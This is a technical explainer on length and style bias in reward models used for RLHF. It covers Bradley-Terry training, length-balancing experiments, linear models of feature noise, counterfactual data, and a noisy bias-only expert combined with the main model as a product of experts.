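# Perturbing training data to remove length and style bias from reward models

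## Preference data, reward models and the pull of length

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number scoring how good the answer is. Developers use these scores to steer language models toward answers people like, most often through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The reward model learns to score from preference pairs. Each pair has a prompt and two answers, and a person or an AI judge has marked one answer as chosen and the other as rejected.

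In many collections of preference pairs, the chosen answer is, on average, the longer one. Reward models trained on these pairs often show length bias, meaning they score a longer answer higher than a shorter one of equal quality. Bold type, lists, headings and stock phrases can have a similar effect. One family of remedies perturbs the training data by changing the inputs, pairings or labels so that length or style no longer predicts which answer was chosen. The main danger is that a perturbation can also remove information the reward model needs.

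### From a ranked pair to a score

Most reward models rest on a statistical model of paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If the reward model gives the two answers the scores r_chosen and r_rejected, the Bradley-Terry model puts the probability that the chosen answer wins at

P(chosen beats rejected) = σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ turns any gap between the scores into a number between 0 and 1, and a gap of zero gives 0.5. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. In practice that means minimizing, on average over all pairs,

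loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected).

Suppose that early in training the chosen answer scores 0.4 and the rejected one 1.2. The gap is −0.8, the model gives the actual choice a probability of 0.31, and the loss is 1.17. The slope of the loss with respect to the gap is −(1 − 0.31) = −0.69, so a training step pushes the chosen score up and the rejected score down fairly strongly. Some steps later the scores are 1.5 and 0.3. The gap is now 1.2, the probability 0.77 and the loss 0.26, and the slope has shrunk to −0.23. Adding ten points to both scores would change nothing, since the loss depends only on the gap. The formula also doesn't include why the chosen answer won, so any difference between the two answers can open the gap, whether it is a correct fact or forty extra words.

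In reinforcement learning, the language model being trained (the policy) writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the policy toward higher scores while a penalty keeps it near its starting point. Best-of-N sampling leaves the policy unchanged, draws N answers from it for each prompt, and keeps the one with the highest score. Direct preference optimization (DPO) needs no separate reward model. It trains the policy on the preference pairs with the same loss used to train reward models, but replaces each score with a multiple of the log-ratio between the policy's probability for the answer and a frozen reference model's.

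DPO can still depend on a reward model to label its training pairs. In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) scored five answers to each prompt with a reward model, then used the highest-scoring answer as chosen and the lowest-scoring as rejected. Any length bias in the reward model therefore passes into the pairs.

### Length as a predictor of the label

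The preference for longer answers is usually modest. In *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a human-annotated dataset, preferred answers are 8.7% longer than the others on general prompts, 10.6% on science and engineering, 19.4% on code and 3.6% in the multilingual part. They also contain more markup, with an average of 3.5 bold markers against 2.3 on general prompts. AI judges also tend to favor longer text. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four AI judges compared summaries, and the longer one won about 74% of the decided pairs, although winner and loser differed by only 13 or 14 words on average.

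Some preference datasets have almost no length bias. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) describes one in which chosen answers average 956 characters and rejected ones 940, a difference too small for length alone to separate them. In *PIKA* (2025), a reward model picking the best of five candidates chose the longest for 30.8% of prompts, compared with the 20% expected by chance.

Where labels lean toward longer answers, counting tokens (the word pieces that language models process) already predicts many of them. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) tested the rule "the longer answer wins" on three datasets that were standard at the time, and it was right for 55.7%, 59.6% and 63.1% of pairs. A model that scores every answer alike has a loss of 0.693 per pair. On the dataset with 63.1%, a model that always scored the longer answer 0.54 points higher, using no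 other information, would have a loss of 0.658. This reduction is small, but it is available from the first steps of training, whereas telling a true explanation from a false one takes knowledge that the network may not have.

Overall accuracy can hide a reward model's reliance on length. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) therefore splits the test pairs by whether the chosen or the rejected answer is longer. A model that always prefers the longer answer would score 100% on the first group and 0% on the second.

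### Padding and needed detail

Length is a surface feature, meaning a property of an answer's form. A feature is spurious when it predicts the preference label in the training data without being a reason for the preference. Length can be spurious in some pairs and not in others. Shinoda and colleagues illustrate the spurious case with two answers to the question of why leaves change color in autumn. One runs to several paragraphs with bold type and invents an "autumn hormone", while the other correctly explains the loss of chlorophyll in two sentences. The reward model FsfairX scored the long, false answer slightly higher, at −3.0312 compared with −3.0468 for the short, correct one.

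Sometimes an answer is longer because it contains something the reader asked for, such as every step of a proof. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) divides preference into desirability, which covers qualities such as correctness that do not depend on length, and information mass, the amount of information, which does depend on it. To separate their effects, the experimenters prompted models for different kinds of long answer, one full of trivia and tangential anecdotes, another that goes deeper into the core of the question. Only the second gives a reader a reason to prefer it. The effect of length on preference also depends on the prompt. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) estimates that an answer one standard deviation longer wins 60% of comparisons, and that this rises to 66% when one of the study's prompt scores is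 one standard deviation higher.

A correlation between length and reward therefore does not establish a bias, because it does not separate padding from needed detail. This limits what we can conclude from the early measurements.

### The 2023 measurements and the attempt at balancing

Singhal and colleagues worked with Llama-7B, a small open model from early 2023, so their numbers are out of date, though their questions are less so. They used WebGPT (19,600 comparisons of answers to open questions, with human labels), Stack (100,000 pairs of technical answers, ranked by upvotes) and RLCD (40,000 synthetic pairs, whose rejected answers came from prompts that asked for unhelpful output). For each prompt they drew eight answers and correlated length with reward. They then repeated the training on data balanced by length. To balance it, they sorted pairs into bins by the difference in length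 and discarded pairs until the chosen answer was, say, twenty tokens longer as often as twenty tokens shorter.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length-reward correlation, standard data | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Length-reward correlation, balanced data | −0.13 | −0.09 | 0.62 |
| Accuracy on test pairs, standard data | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Accuracy on test pairs, balanced data | 52.6% | 61.9% | 73.1% |

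Balancing had a different result on each dataset. On Stack, it removed the reward model's correlation with length and left its accuracy well above chance. A policy trained against this reward model wrote answers averaging 148 tokens, down from 203 before training, and simulated annotators preferred them to answers from ordinary training 57% of the time. On WebGPT, balancing also removed the correlation, but the reward model lost nearly everything else it had learned. On RLCD, the correlation barely changed, and accuracy still fell by seven points.

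To find out why, Singhal and colleagues tracked the score gap of every training pair over several epochs. Most gaps stayed near zero, so the reward model had learned little from those pairs. On the few pairs with large gaps, it mostly favored the longer answer, including when it was confidently wrong. The researchers infer that a small set of easy, length-driven pairs may dominate training even in balanced data. Balancing may also fail for a simpler reason. It makes the token count uninformative but leaves other features that usually accompany length, such as the number of points an answer makes. If those still predict the label, the reward model will keep scoring long answers higher. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites a 2025 study on other datasets in which length balancing also lowered both accuracy and the correlation between reward and length.

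The bias also affected policies trained with these reward models. After reinforcement learning on WebGPT, answers grew from 100 to 230 tokens. When Singhal and colleagues compared only answers of similar length, 2% of the gain in reward remained on WebGPT, 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack. They also trained policies without the reward model, rewarding only closeness to a longer target length. Against the starting model, these policies won 56%, 59% and 64% of comparisons on WebGPT, Stack and RLCD, compared with 58%, 58% and 63% for policies trained with the real reward models. The judges were language models that may favor length themselves, as the team concedes, so the similar win rates are weaker evidence than they appear. DPO also lengthened answers, from 100 to 164 tokens on WebGPT.

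A more recent paper, *HelpSteer3-Preference*, suggests that a modest length gap in preference data can make a policy's answers much longer. It reports on two reward models built on Llama-3.3-70B, one trained on English and code pairs with length gaps of 8.7% to 19.4%, and the other on multilingual pairs with a gap of 3.6%. On a benchmark where both answers were concise, the English model picked the right one 84.6% of the time and the multilingual model 84.7%. When the wrong answer was verbose, accuracy fell to 59.8% for the English model and 78.3% for the multilingual one. Reinforcement learning against the English model then produced answers more than three times as long as before, far outside the range of the training data, while the multilingual model left length almost unchanged. The two sets of pairs also differ in language, prompt source and the company that annotated them, so the length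 gap is a likely but unproven cause.

### Holding correctness fixed

A cleaner test varies length while keeping correctness fixed. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) builds such a test from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school math problems. For each problem, a small language model wrote a wrong answer and a correct one, which averaged about 184 and 171 words. The same model then rewrote the correct answer to be much wordier with the same result, raising its average to 477 words. The test checks whether each of five reward models ranks the correct answer above the wrong one, first with the concise version and then with the verbose one. A reward model without length bias would do equally well both times. Three of the models come from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family, one comes from the Allen Institute for AI (AllenAI), and one is a 2023 model built on DeBERTa.

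| Reward model | Correct answer concise | Correct answer verbose |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |

The DeBERTa model has the classic bias toward longer answers. It cannot distinguish correct from incorrect answers of similar length, but appears accurate when the correct answer is longer. The four newer models have the opposite bias, and too often score a short wrong answer above a long correct one. Fein and colleagues attribute this to training data that developers had curated against verbosity. If so, the developers over-corrected, reducing the influence of length so much that the reward models became less accurate. Some of the drop in accuracy when the correct answer is longer may be legitimate, because a small model that pads out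 a solution can make mistakes in the added steps, which a good reward model should detect. The AllenAI model's 25-point drop seems too large to be explained this way.

The same reward models look different when correctness is not held fixed. Across the answers in RewardBench2, a general benchmark, the rank correlation between length and reward was 0.61 for DeBERTa and still between 0.27 and 0.47 for the four newer models. Among 64 answers to the same prompt, the newer models' average correlations were only −0.06 to 0.13 on general instructions and within 0.03 of zero on the math problems. A developer who looked only at the benchmark-wide figure would conclude that these models still over-reward length, and might push them further toward short answers, which they already favor too much on math.

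The old bias also persists in ordinary conversation. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BiasReducer*, collected human comparisons in which style favored the answer that people rejected. Five reward models matched the human choice in 32.8% of these pairs on average, well below the 50% expected by chance. One of the five, from the same Skywork-Reward-V2 family that gives wordy math answers lower scores, matched it in 22.9%. Selecting pairs where people went against the usual pattern also selects for human mistakes, so the models' true accuracy is probably somewhat higher. Still, one family of reward models can penalize length on math problems and reward style in chat, so a single correction for length would not fit both.

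Fein and colleagues try to remove length bias after the reward model has been trained. They average its internal activations separately for verbose and concise correct answers, take the difference as a "length direction", and remove whatever lies along that direction before the model computes its score. With the verbose correct answers, the AllenAI model's accuracy rose from 56.2% to 75.5%, while DeBERTa's fell from 83.7% to 46.6%, roughly its accuracy without the length cue. Mean accuracy on RewardBench2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. In best-of-64 selection on math problems, the share of correct picks rose from 62.1% to 62.8%, and nearly all of that gain came from DeBERTa.

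Perturbations intervene earlier, while the reward model is still learning. Developers can add noise to the input of a second model, a bias-only expert trained alongside the reward model to absorb the surface signal. The noise is meant to leave the expert little to learn from besides length. Developers can also pair a prompt with an answer written for a different prompt, as Singhal and colleagues tried in an augmentation with random answers. They can make an answer longer or plainer without changing its content, or change the content, for instance by planting an error, and keep the surface the same. Finally, they can label two answers that differ only in form as a tie.

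## What noise does to a fitted model in the linear case

Each of these perturbations relies on a model shifting weight between features when one becomes less reliable. In linear regression, a short calculation gives the size of the shift. *Explaining the Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues, 2020) used this calculation to explain why some edited training texts help classifiers, then tested the idea by putting random words into training data. The paper studied classifiers rather than reward models, but they had the same problem. For instance, an earlier classifier trained on film reviews gave "horror" a strongly negative weight and "romance" a strongly positive one, although both words name a genre rather than express an opinion.

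### One cause and two features

In their model, a hidden cause z drives two features, x1 and x2, and only x1 affects the label y:

x1 = b·z + u1

x2 = c·z + u2

y = a·x1 + uy

The letters a, b and c are fixed coefficients. The hidden cause and the three disturbances u1, u2 and uy are independent and normally distributed with mean zero. In a preference pair, x1 could be the difference in quality between the two answers, x2 the difference in length, and y the strength of the annotator's preference. The hidden cause might be the care that went into each answer, since careful writers tend to write better and longer answers.

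Least-squares regression predicts y as β1·x1 + β2·x2, using the weights that minimize the average squared error. With exact values of both features and plenty of data, the fitted weights are β1 = a and β2 = 0. Length still correlates with the label, but it doesn't improve the prediction once quality is included.

Now suppose the regression gets only a noisy version of x1, with random error of variance s added to it. Let Vz, V1 and V2 be the variances of z, u1 and u2, and let D = Vz(b²V2 + c²V1) + V1V2. The weights become

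β1 = a·D / (D + s(c²Vz + V2))

β2 = a·b·c·s·Vz / (D + s(c²Vz + V2)).

As s grows, the causal feature's weight shrinks toward zero, and the spurious feature's weight grows toward a·b·c·Vz / (c²Vz + V2), the weight it would have if x1 were missing.

*Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (Westfall and Yarkoni, 2016) illustrates the reason with simulated data for 120 summer days. Hot weather raises both ice cream sales and deaths in swimming pools, so the two correlate at 0.49. The correlation falls to −0.02 after controlling for the recorded temperature, but only to 0.33 after controlling for people's ratings of how hot it felt, which are much noisier. Ice cream sales contain information about the temperature that the ratings lack, and the regression uses it. Similarly, length can give a reward model information about quality when its own estimate is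 poor.

Collecting more data of the same kind does not help. In Westfall and Yarkoni's analysis, larger samples make the false finding more certain, because the regression estimates the wrong weight more precisely. They also found that false findings were most common when the measurements were moderately reliable. Zoh, Thomas and colleagues (2025), in *Adjusting for covariates representing potential confounders, mediators, or competing predictors*, traced that pattern to an assumption that both predictors are equally noisy, under which a very poor measure of quality would do less harm than a mediocre one. When only the causal predictor is noisy, the spurious association always grows with the noise. Length bias is closer to this case, since software can count tokens exactly but a reward model has to infer quality from the text.

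### The case with every constant equal to 1

Setting all coefficients and variances to 1 makes the formulas easier to follow. Both features then have variance 2 and their covariance is 1. With noise of variance s on x1, the weights are

β1 = 3 / (3 + 2s) and β2 = s / (3 + 2s).

Without noise, the coefficients are 1 and 0. At s = 1 they are 0.6 and 0.2, so the regression gives length a positive weight even though length has no effect on the label.

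Adding noise of variance t to x2 changes the ratio of the weights to β2/β1 = s / (3 + 2t). The relative weight of the spurious feature, x2, therefore rises with noise on the causal feature, x1, and falls with noise on x2. If s is zero, the ratio is zero for any t, so adding noise to x2 can help only when x1 is measured imperfectly.

| Noise variance on x1 | Noise variance on x2 | Weight on x1 | Weight on x2 | Variance of y explained |
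|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | any | 1 | 0 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.600 | 0.200 | 1.40 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.625 | 0.125 | 1.38 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.647 | 0.059 | 1.35 |
| 1 | unlimited | 0.667 | 0 | 1.33 |

The last column shows how much of the label's total variance of 3 the regression explains in the training distribution. Unlimited noise on x2 removes the spurious weight, but explained variance falls from 1.40 to 1.33 because the regression can no longer use length to make up for what the noisy measure of quality misses.

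Whether the loss is worth taking depends on where the developer will use the model. On data like the training data, ignoring length raises the average squared error from 1.60 to 1.67. If length keeps its variance but is no longer related to quality, the regression with weights 0.6 and 0.2 has an error of 1.76, while the one that ignores length stays at 1.67. The difference can grow much larger when a policy is trained against the score. With a weight of 0.2, padding that raises x2 by 5 units adds one point to the predicted preference without changing the real preference.

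A stronger spurious feature makes the trade-off steeper. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) simulates two classes in which shape determines the label and color agrees with the label at a chosen rate. The test data reverses the agreement between color and label. With 98% agreement in training, an ordinary classifier approaches 99% accuracy on the training data but falls to 14% on the test data. A classifier that uses only shape stays near 85% on both. A comparison on data like the training set would therefore show the better, shape-only classifier trailing by about 14 points.

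The trade-off also appears when the label comes before the text. In a second version of their model, Kaushik and colleagues let y cause x1, as when a reviewer's opinion shapes the review. The regression then gives weight to both features even without measurement error, because x1 is an imperfect sign of y. With all constants at 1, the weights are 0.625 on x1 and 0.125 on x2. Adding noise to x2 therefore shifts weight to x1 even if both features were measured perfectly beforehand. Human annotation fits the first version better, since the annotator reads the answers and then chooses. The synthetic RLCD pairs described earlier are closer to the second, because a prompt asking for unhelpful output fixed the rejected answer's label before a model wrote it.

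### Noise as a penalty on weights

Adding noise to a feature has the same effect as penalizing large weights on it. *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization* (Wager, Wang and Liang, 2013) shows that this equivalence is exact for linear regression. Training on many noisy copies of the data, with noise of variance σ² on every feature, is the same as ridge regression on the clean data, with a penalty proportional to σ² times the sum of the squared weights. If noise is added only to x2, the penalty applies only to β2.

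Reward models use the Bradley-Terry loss. If the score is a weighted sum of features, this amounts to logistic regression on the differences between the chosen and the rejected answer. For logistic regression, Wager and colleagues derive an approximate penalty. Applied to noise of variance t on the length difference alone, their derivation gives

penalty ≈ ½ · t · β2² · Σ p(1 − p),

where p is the predicted probability that the chosen answer wins, and the sum runs over all training pairs. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 for a pair the model cannot decide and about 0.05 for one it predicts with 95% confidence. Noise therefore does little on pairs where the model is already confident. That matters for length bias, since the confident pairs in Singhal and colleagues' experiments were mostly the length-driven ones. The approximation does understate the penalty for very confident predictions, so the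 effect there is somewhat stronger than the formula suggests.

The equivalence with ridge regression also shows why uniform noise is a poor remedy. In the worked example with exact measurements, noise of variance 1 on both features changes the weights from 1 and 0 to 0.625 and 0.125, so the spurious feature gains a weight it did not have before. Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, prove a general result of this kind for regressions with many features. On average, linear regression learns a spurious correlation only when it has a penalty. Given enough data for the number of features, the penalty with the lowest error on data like the training data lies in a range where a stronger penalty still increases reliance on the spurious feature. Tuning a penalty on ordinary held-out data would therefore leave some of the bias in place.

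Bombari and Mondelli's work also helps connect the linear case to neural networks. Kaushik and colleagues had argued informally that a network trained on limited data learns an imperfect representation of the causal feature, which then acts like a noisy measurement. Bombari and Mondelli study a simple network with random, fixed first-layer weights and far more parameters than training examples. They prove that its predictions approach those of a ridge regression with a positive penalty, even if the developer sets no penalty. They also trained small two-layer networks on colored digits and on photographs of boats and trucks. With little or no penalty, these networks picked up spurious correlations that the linear theory does not predict. A reward model is much larger and starts from a pretrained language model, so these results apply to it only by analogy. They do suggest that exact measurement,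 the case in which adding noise to x2 is pointless, is rare in practice.

### Random words in film reviews

To test the predictions on text, Kaushik and colleagues needed to know which words were causal. They used 1,700 film reviews that human editors had revised to express the opposite opinion, changing only what was necessary. The words the editors changed were the causal feature, and all other words were the non-causal feature. The researchers replaced a growing share of either group with random words from the vocabulary, trained classifiers on the result, and repeated each run five times. They tested the classifiers on ordinary film reviews, the revised film reviews, and Yelp reviews of businesses.

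The table gives the accuracy, in percent, of two of the classifiers. One is a support vector machine (SVM), a linear method applied here to word frequencies. The other is BERT, a pretrained language model from 2018. "Judgment words" are the words the editors changed.

| | No noise | Half of judgment words | All judgment words | Half of other words | All other words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM, film reviews | 87.8 | 84.5 | 76.7 | 82.4 | 78.0 |
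| SVM, Yelp | 79.9 | 71.4 | 51.5 | 84.1 | 81.4 |
| SVM, reversed film reviews | 51.8 | 33.5 | 17.1 | 63.7 | 74.3 |
| BERT, film reviews | 87.4 | 84.3 | 69.0 | 85.8 | 71.3 |
| BERT, Yelp | 83.7 | 80.2 | 52.3 | 78.3 | 70.1 |
| BERT, reversed film reviews | 82.2 | 67.5 | 31.8 | 92.8 | 81.0 |

The SVM behaves much as the linear model predicts. Replacing all the judgment words lowered its accuracy by about 11 points on film reviews and by 28.7 points on Yelp (28.4 if calculated from the accuracies the paper lists). Replacing all the other words lowered accuracy by about 10 points on film reviews but raised it by 1.5 points on Yelp. The gain on Yelp was largest, at 4.2 points, when half of the other words were replaced.

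The reversed reviews show the shift in weight most clearly. An SVM trained without judgment words got only 17.1% of them right, below the 50% expected from guessing. It had learned to classify by words such as genre names, which now accompanied the opposite opinion. Replacing the non-judgment words instead raised accuracy on these reviews from 51.8% to 74.3%.

On Yelp, BERT gained only from light noise. Its accuracy rose from 83.7% to 85.4% with 10% of the non-causal words replaced, but fell to 70.1% with all of them replaced. On the reversed reviews, it still gained with 80% replaced, but lost slightly with all replaced. Non-causal words greatly outnumber judgment words in a review, so replacing them all made most of the text random. A likely reason for the loss is that BERT interprets words in context, and this noise destroys the context. In the linear model, noise on x2 leaves x1 intact,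 whereas in a sentence, noise on the words around "good" can hide whether the reviewer wrote "not good".

The gains also depended on people identifying the causal words. When the researchers instead chose the words by a neural network's attention weights, which indicate how much it uses each word, the pattern largely disappeared. Replacing the high-attention words lowered the SVM's Yelp accuracy by 4.0 points, and replacing the rest lowered it by 5.5. A trained network may give high attention to the same shortcuts that the noise is meant to break. Human marking was not always enough. On a second collection of film reviews, in which people had highlighted the words that justified the label, full noise on the remaining words lowered the SVM's Yelp accuracy by 14.6 points, almost as much as noise on the highlighted words did (16.9 points).

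### The inference task

Kaushik and colleagues ran the same test on natural language inference, where a classifier decides whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. They trained BERT on pairs with at least ten marked words. Noise on all the marked words lowered accuracy by about 20 points on similar data and by 21.3 to 31.5 points on four other test sets. Noise on all the unmarked words lowered it by 6.2 points on similar data and by 2.3 to 5.5 points on the others. The marked words mattered more, but the predicted gain did not appear.

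Noise on unmarked words caused a smaller loss partly because many of the selected pairs had far more marked than unmarked words, so the same percentage of noise changed fewer unmarked words. When the researchers kept only pairs with similar numbers of both, full noise on the unmarked words lowered performance by 15.1 points on similar data and by 4.4 to 15.0 points on the other test sets.

The missing gain has at least two possible explanations. First, a spurious feature can remain useful in new data, in which case removing it brings no benefit. Kaushik and colleagues give the example of a classifier that learns links between genre and opinion from book reviews. Those links would probably fail for kitchen appliances but could still hold for audiobooks. Second, the marked words may not cleanly separate cause from background. *Practical Benefits of Feature Feedback Under Distribution Shift*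 (2021), which trained models to use human-marked words, also found improvements on unfamiliar data for opinion classification but not for inference. In the inference data, marked words covered a larger share of the vocabulary and were more common in pairs where one sentence follows from the other, so a model could treat their mere presence as a clue to the label.

### Choosing where to put the noise

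The effect of noise on a reward model depends on which feature it affects. Replacing random words throughout an answer damages the content but leaves the token count unchanged. In the linear model, this adds noise to x1 and keeps x2 exact, so it should make length bias worse. This effect is useful if the noisy text goes only to a bias-only expert.

Noise on length should do the opposite, but the linear model makes this look easier than it is because it has a single causal feature and everything else is spurious. Real preferences have several causes, sometimes including length or the detail that comes with it. Suppose that y = x1 + 0.5·x2 + uy, with both features measured exactly and the other constants still at 1. Unlimited noise on x2 then changes the correct weights of 1 and 0.5 to 1.25 and 0, and explained variance falls from 3.50 to 3.13. The noise removes a justified weight as readily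 as a spurious one. Editing the text instead can cause a related problem. Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, show that causal features the edits leave unchanged can lose weight as if they were spurious.

Kaushik and colleagues call their analysis speculative and acknowledge the gap between neatly separated variables and real text. The gap is especially wide for length, because adding or removing words usually changes the content too. An added sentence may inform, repeat or distract, and a deleted one may have contained the point the annotator valued. If the edits in the worked example add independent noise of variance 1 to both quality (x1) and length (x2), the weight on length falls only slightly, from 0.2 to 0.18, while the weight on quality falls from 0.6 to 0.45. Length then counts for 40% as much as quality, up from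 33%.

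## Adding noise to the input of a second, length-reading model

Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) introduced the noisy bias-only expert to reward modeling in *Loose lips sink ships*. They trained a large model and a small one together, added noise to the small model's input, and discarded the small model after training. Their language models date from 2022 and 2023, so the numerical results are dated, but later work still builds on the design.

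### Training two experts and keeping one

The large model, or main expert, has 7 billion parameters and starts from a language model that Shen and colleagues had already fine-tuned on example answers. The small model is the bias-only expert, a 560-million-parameter version of the open model BLOOMZ. Each has an extra layer that turns its final internal state into a single score. Training on a preference pair works as follows:

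1. The main expert receives the prompt and both answers as clean text. The bias-only expert receives them with Gaussian noise on the token embeddings, the vectors that represent each token inside the model. In symbols, X' = X + N, where X is the original input and N the noise.
2. Each expert scores both answers, and a formula combines the experts' scores into one prediction of which answer won.
3. The Bradley-Terry loss on the combined prediction updates both experts.

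After training, only the main expert supplies rewards for reinforcement learning.

The noise changes the values in the vectors but not the number of vectors. A fifty-token answer still becomes fifty vectors, so the bias-only expert can still use its length even when the noise hides the words. The expert's small size and higher learning rate should also steer it toward simple patterns. Shen and colleagues describe its learning rate as typically three times the main expert's, but the rates they list are 0.000008 and 0.000005, a ratio of only 1.6.

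### Multiplying two predictions

The formula that joins the two experts comes from Hinton's *Training Products of Experts by Minimizing Contrastive Divergence* (2002), which proposed combining models by multiplying their probability distributions and rescaling the result to sum to 1. Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, used such a product to keep classifiers from relying on known shortcuts. They first trained a model that could use only the shortcut, froze it, and then trained the main classifier in a product with it. At test time they used the main classifier alone.

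Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson (2019), in *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora*, trained both models at the same time, as Shen and colleagues later did. In one of the 2019 paper's tests, a classifier decided whether evidence supported a claim, while the bias-only model saw only the claim. On test data where the claim alone did not help predict the answer, using the product of the two models' predictions raised accuracy from 56.5% to 66.3%.

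For a preference pair, the product has a simple form. Let Δmain be the main expert's score for the chosen answer minus its score for the rejected one, and let Δbias be the same gap for the bias-only expert. Separately, the experts give the chosen answer the probabilities p = σ(Δmain) and q = σ(Δbias). The rescaled product is

P(chosen wins) = pq / (pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)).

Because σ(z) / (1 − σ(z)) = e^z, multiplying the odds adds the gaps, so

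P(chosen wins) = σ(Δmain + Δbias).

For example, if the experts' probabilities are 0.6 and 0.8, the normalized product is 0.48 / (0.48 + 0.08) = 0.86. Training two experts as a product therefore means adding their scores and applying the usual loss to the sum.

Shen and colleagues print a different formula for the combined reward:

r(x, y) = Softmax(log r_main(x, y) + log r_bias(x, y)).

The softmax function exponentiates a set of numbers and rescales them to sum to 1. Clark and colleagues' 2019 formula has the same shape, but it applies to probabilities over classes. Reward scores can be negative, as several averages in Shen and colleagues' results are, and negative numbers have no real logarithm. The formula also doesn't specify which set of numbers the softmax is taken over. For any set, the outputs lie between 0 and 1, so two rewards could differ by at most 1. Under the printed loss,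 the predicted probability could then never exceed σ(1) ≈ 0.73, even when one response is clearly better. Adding the scores avoids these problems and matches the earlier work, so the derivations below use that version.

### How the second expert changes the gradient

The loss on a pair is −log σ(Δmain + Δbias). Its slope with respect to Δmain has the size

1 − σ(Δmain + Δbias),

which measures how strongly a training step pushes the main expert to score the chosen answer higher. The table gives this push for a main expert that has learned nothing about the pair (a gap of 0) and for one that already ranks it correctly (a gap of 3).

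| Bias-only expert | Push when Δmain = 0 | Push when Δmain = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Favors the chosen answer (Δbias = 2) | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| Favors the rejected answer (Δbias = −2) | 0.88 | 0.27 |

When length predicts the correct label, the main expert learns little from the pair. When length predicts the wrong label, the gradient is about seven times as large, and it persists even after the main expert ranks the pair correctly. Sanh, Wolf and colleagues (2020) describe the same pattern for classifiers in *Learning from others' mistakes*. They add that the main model gets its ordinary gradient when the bias-only model gives every label equal probability. For preference pairs, this happens when the two answers are equally long.

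The changed weights can cancel the average push on the main expert to score longer answers higher. In the most length-biased of Singhal and colleagues' three datasets, the longer answer wins 63.1% of pairs. Without a second expert, each pair gives an untrained reward model a push of 0.5 toward the winning answer, so the average push toward longer answers is 0.5 × 0.631 − 0.5 × 0.369 = 0.13. With a second expert that scores the longer answer 0.54 points higher, the gap that corresponds to a 63.1% chance of winning, the push is 0.37 from pairs won by the longer answer and 0.63 from pairs won by the shorter one. The average becomes 0.631 × 0.37 − 0.369 × 0.63, which is zero up to rounding.

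This calculation assumes that the bias-only expert has already learned the effect of length. In joint training, both experts start without it, and the loss depends only on the sum of their scores. The loss is therefore the same whether the main expert rewards length by 0.54 points and the bias-only expert ignores it, or the other way around. Which expert ends up with the length effect depends on which one learns it faster.

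To get a rough sense of the problem's size, suppose both experts detect length equally well, start from zero and follow the same gradient. Their length weights then grow in proportion to their learning rates. With the listed rates, the bias-only expert would account for 8/13 of the 0.54 points and the main expert for the other 0.21. With a learning-rate ratio of three, the main expert's share would be 0.14. Real networks of different sizes won't divide the signal this exactly, but some length bias may well remain in the main expert. Earlier methods had stronger safeguards. Clark and colleagues (2019) and Sanh and colleagues froze the bias-only model before training the main one, and Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues gave the bias-only model its own loss. Shen and colleagues' printed objective has only the combined loss.

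Freezing the bias-only model has a different risk. Multiplying its predictions by the main model's is justified when the shortcut and the remaining information are independent given the label. Clark and colleagues tested a case where they are not. They added a marker to the start of each training text that usually matched the correct one of three labels, and another to the end that showed whether the first was reliable. The bias-only model saw only the first marker. Where that marker was random, the main model should have given the marked label a probability of 33%, but it gave 22.5% on average. It had learned to subtract the bias-only model's prediction, and it kept doing so when used alone. The team fixed this by letting the main model learn how much weight to give the bias-only prediction on each example.

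Length and quality are also unlikely to be independent given the label. In the linear example with every constant equal to 1, a bias-only expert whose only input is length gives it a weight of 0.5, because longer answers tend to be better. If that expert is frozen and the main expert measures quality exactly, their sum fits the labels best when the main expert gives length a weight of −0.5. The main expert would then penalize length when used alone, although length has no effect on the label. Joint training reduces this risk, because the bias-only expert can lower its weight on length as the main expert learns to measure quality.

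### Semantic leakage

The method also depends on the bias-only expert being bad at judging anything except surface features. Suppose two answers have the same length, but the chosen one is correct and the rejected one is false. A bias-only expert that responds only to length scores them equally, so the main expert receives the full push of 0.5. An expert that can detect the error might favor the correct answer by 2 points, which cuts the push to 0.12. If the two experts need a combined gap of 3 points, the main expert has to supply only 1. Once the bias-only expert is removed, the main expert gives the correct answer a 73% chance of winning, compared with 95% for the two experts together.

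The bias-only expert learns content as well as surface features, so discarding it removes content along with the bias. *CoLD* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), which later re-tested the method at different noise strengths, calls this problem semantic leakage.

The loss can be severe in classifiers. Sanh and colleagues trained a 110-million-parameter model on natural language inference. Pairing it with a bias-only model of about 4 million parameters lowered its accuracy on ordinary test data from 84.5% to 81%, but raised its accuracy on examples built to defeat a common shortcut from 27% to 56%. With a 41-million-parameter bias-only model, accuracy on ordinary test data fell to 28%, below the 33% expected from guessing among three labels. The larger bias-only model had learned so much of the real task that the main model had only the exceptions left to learn.

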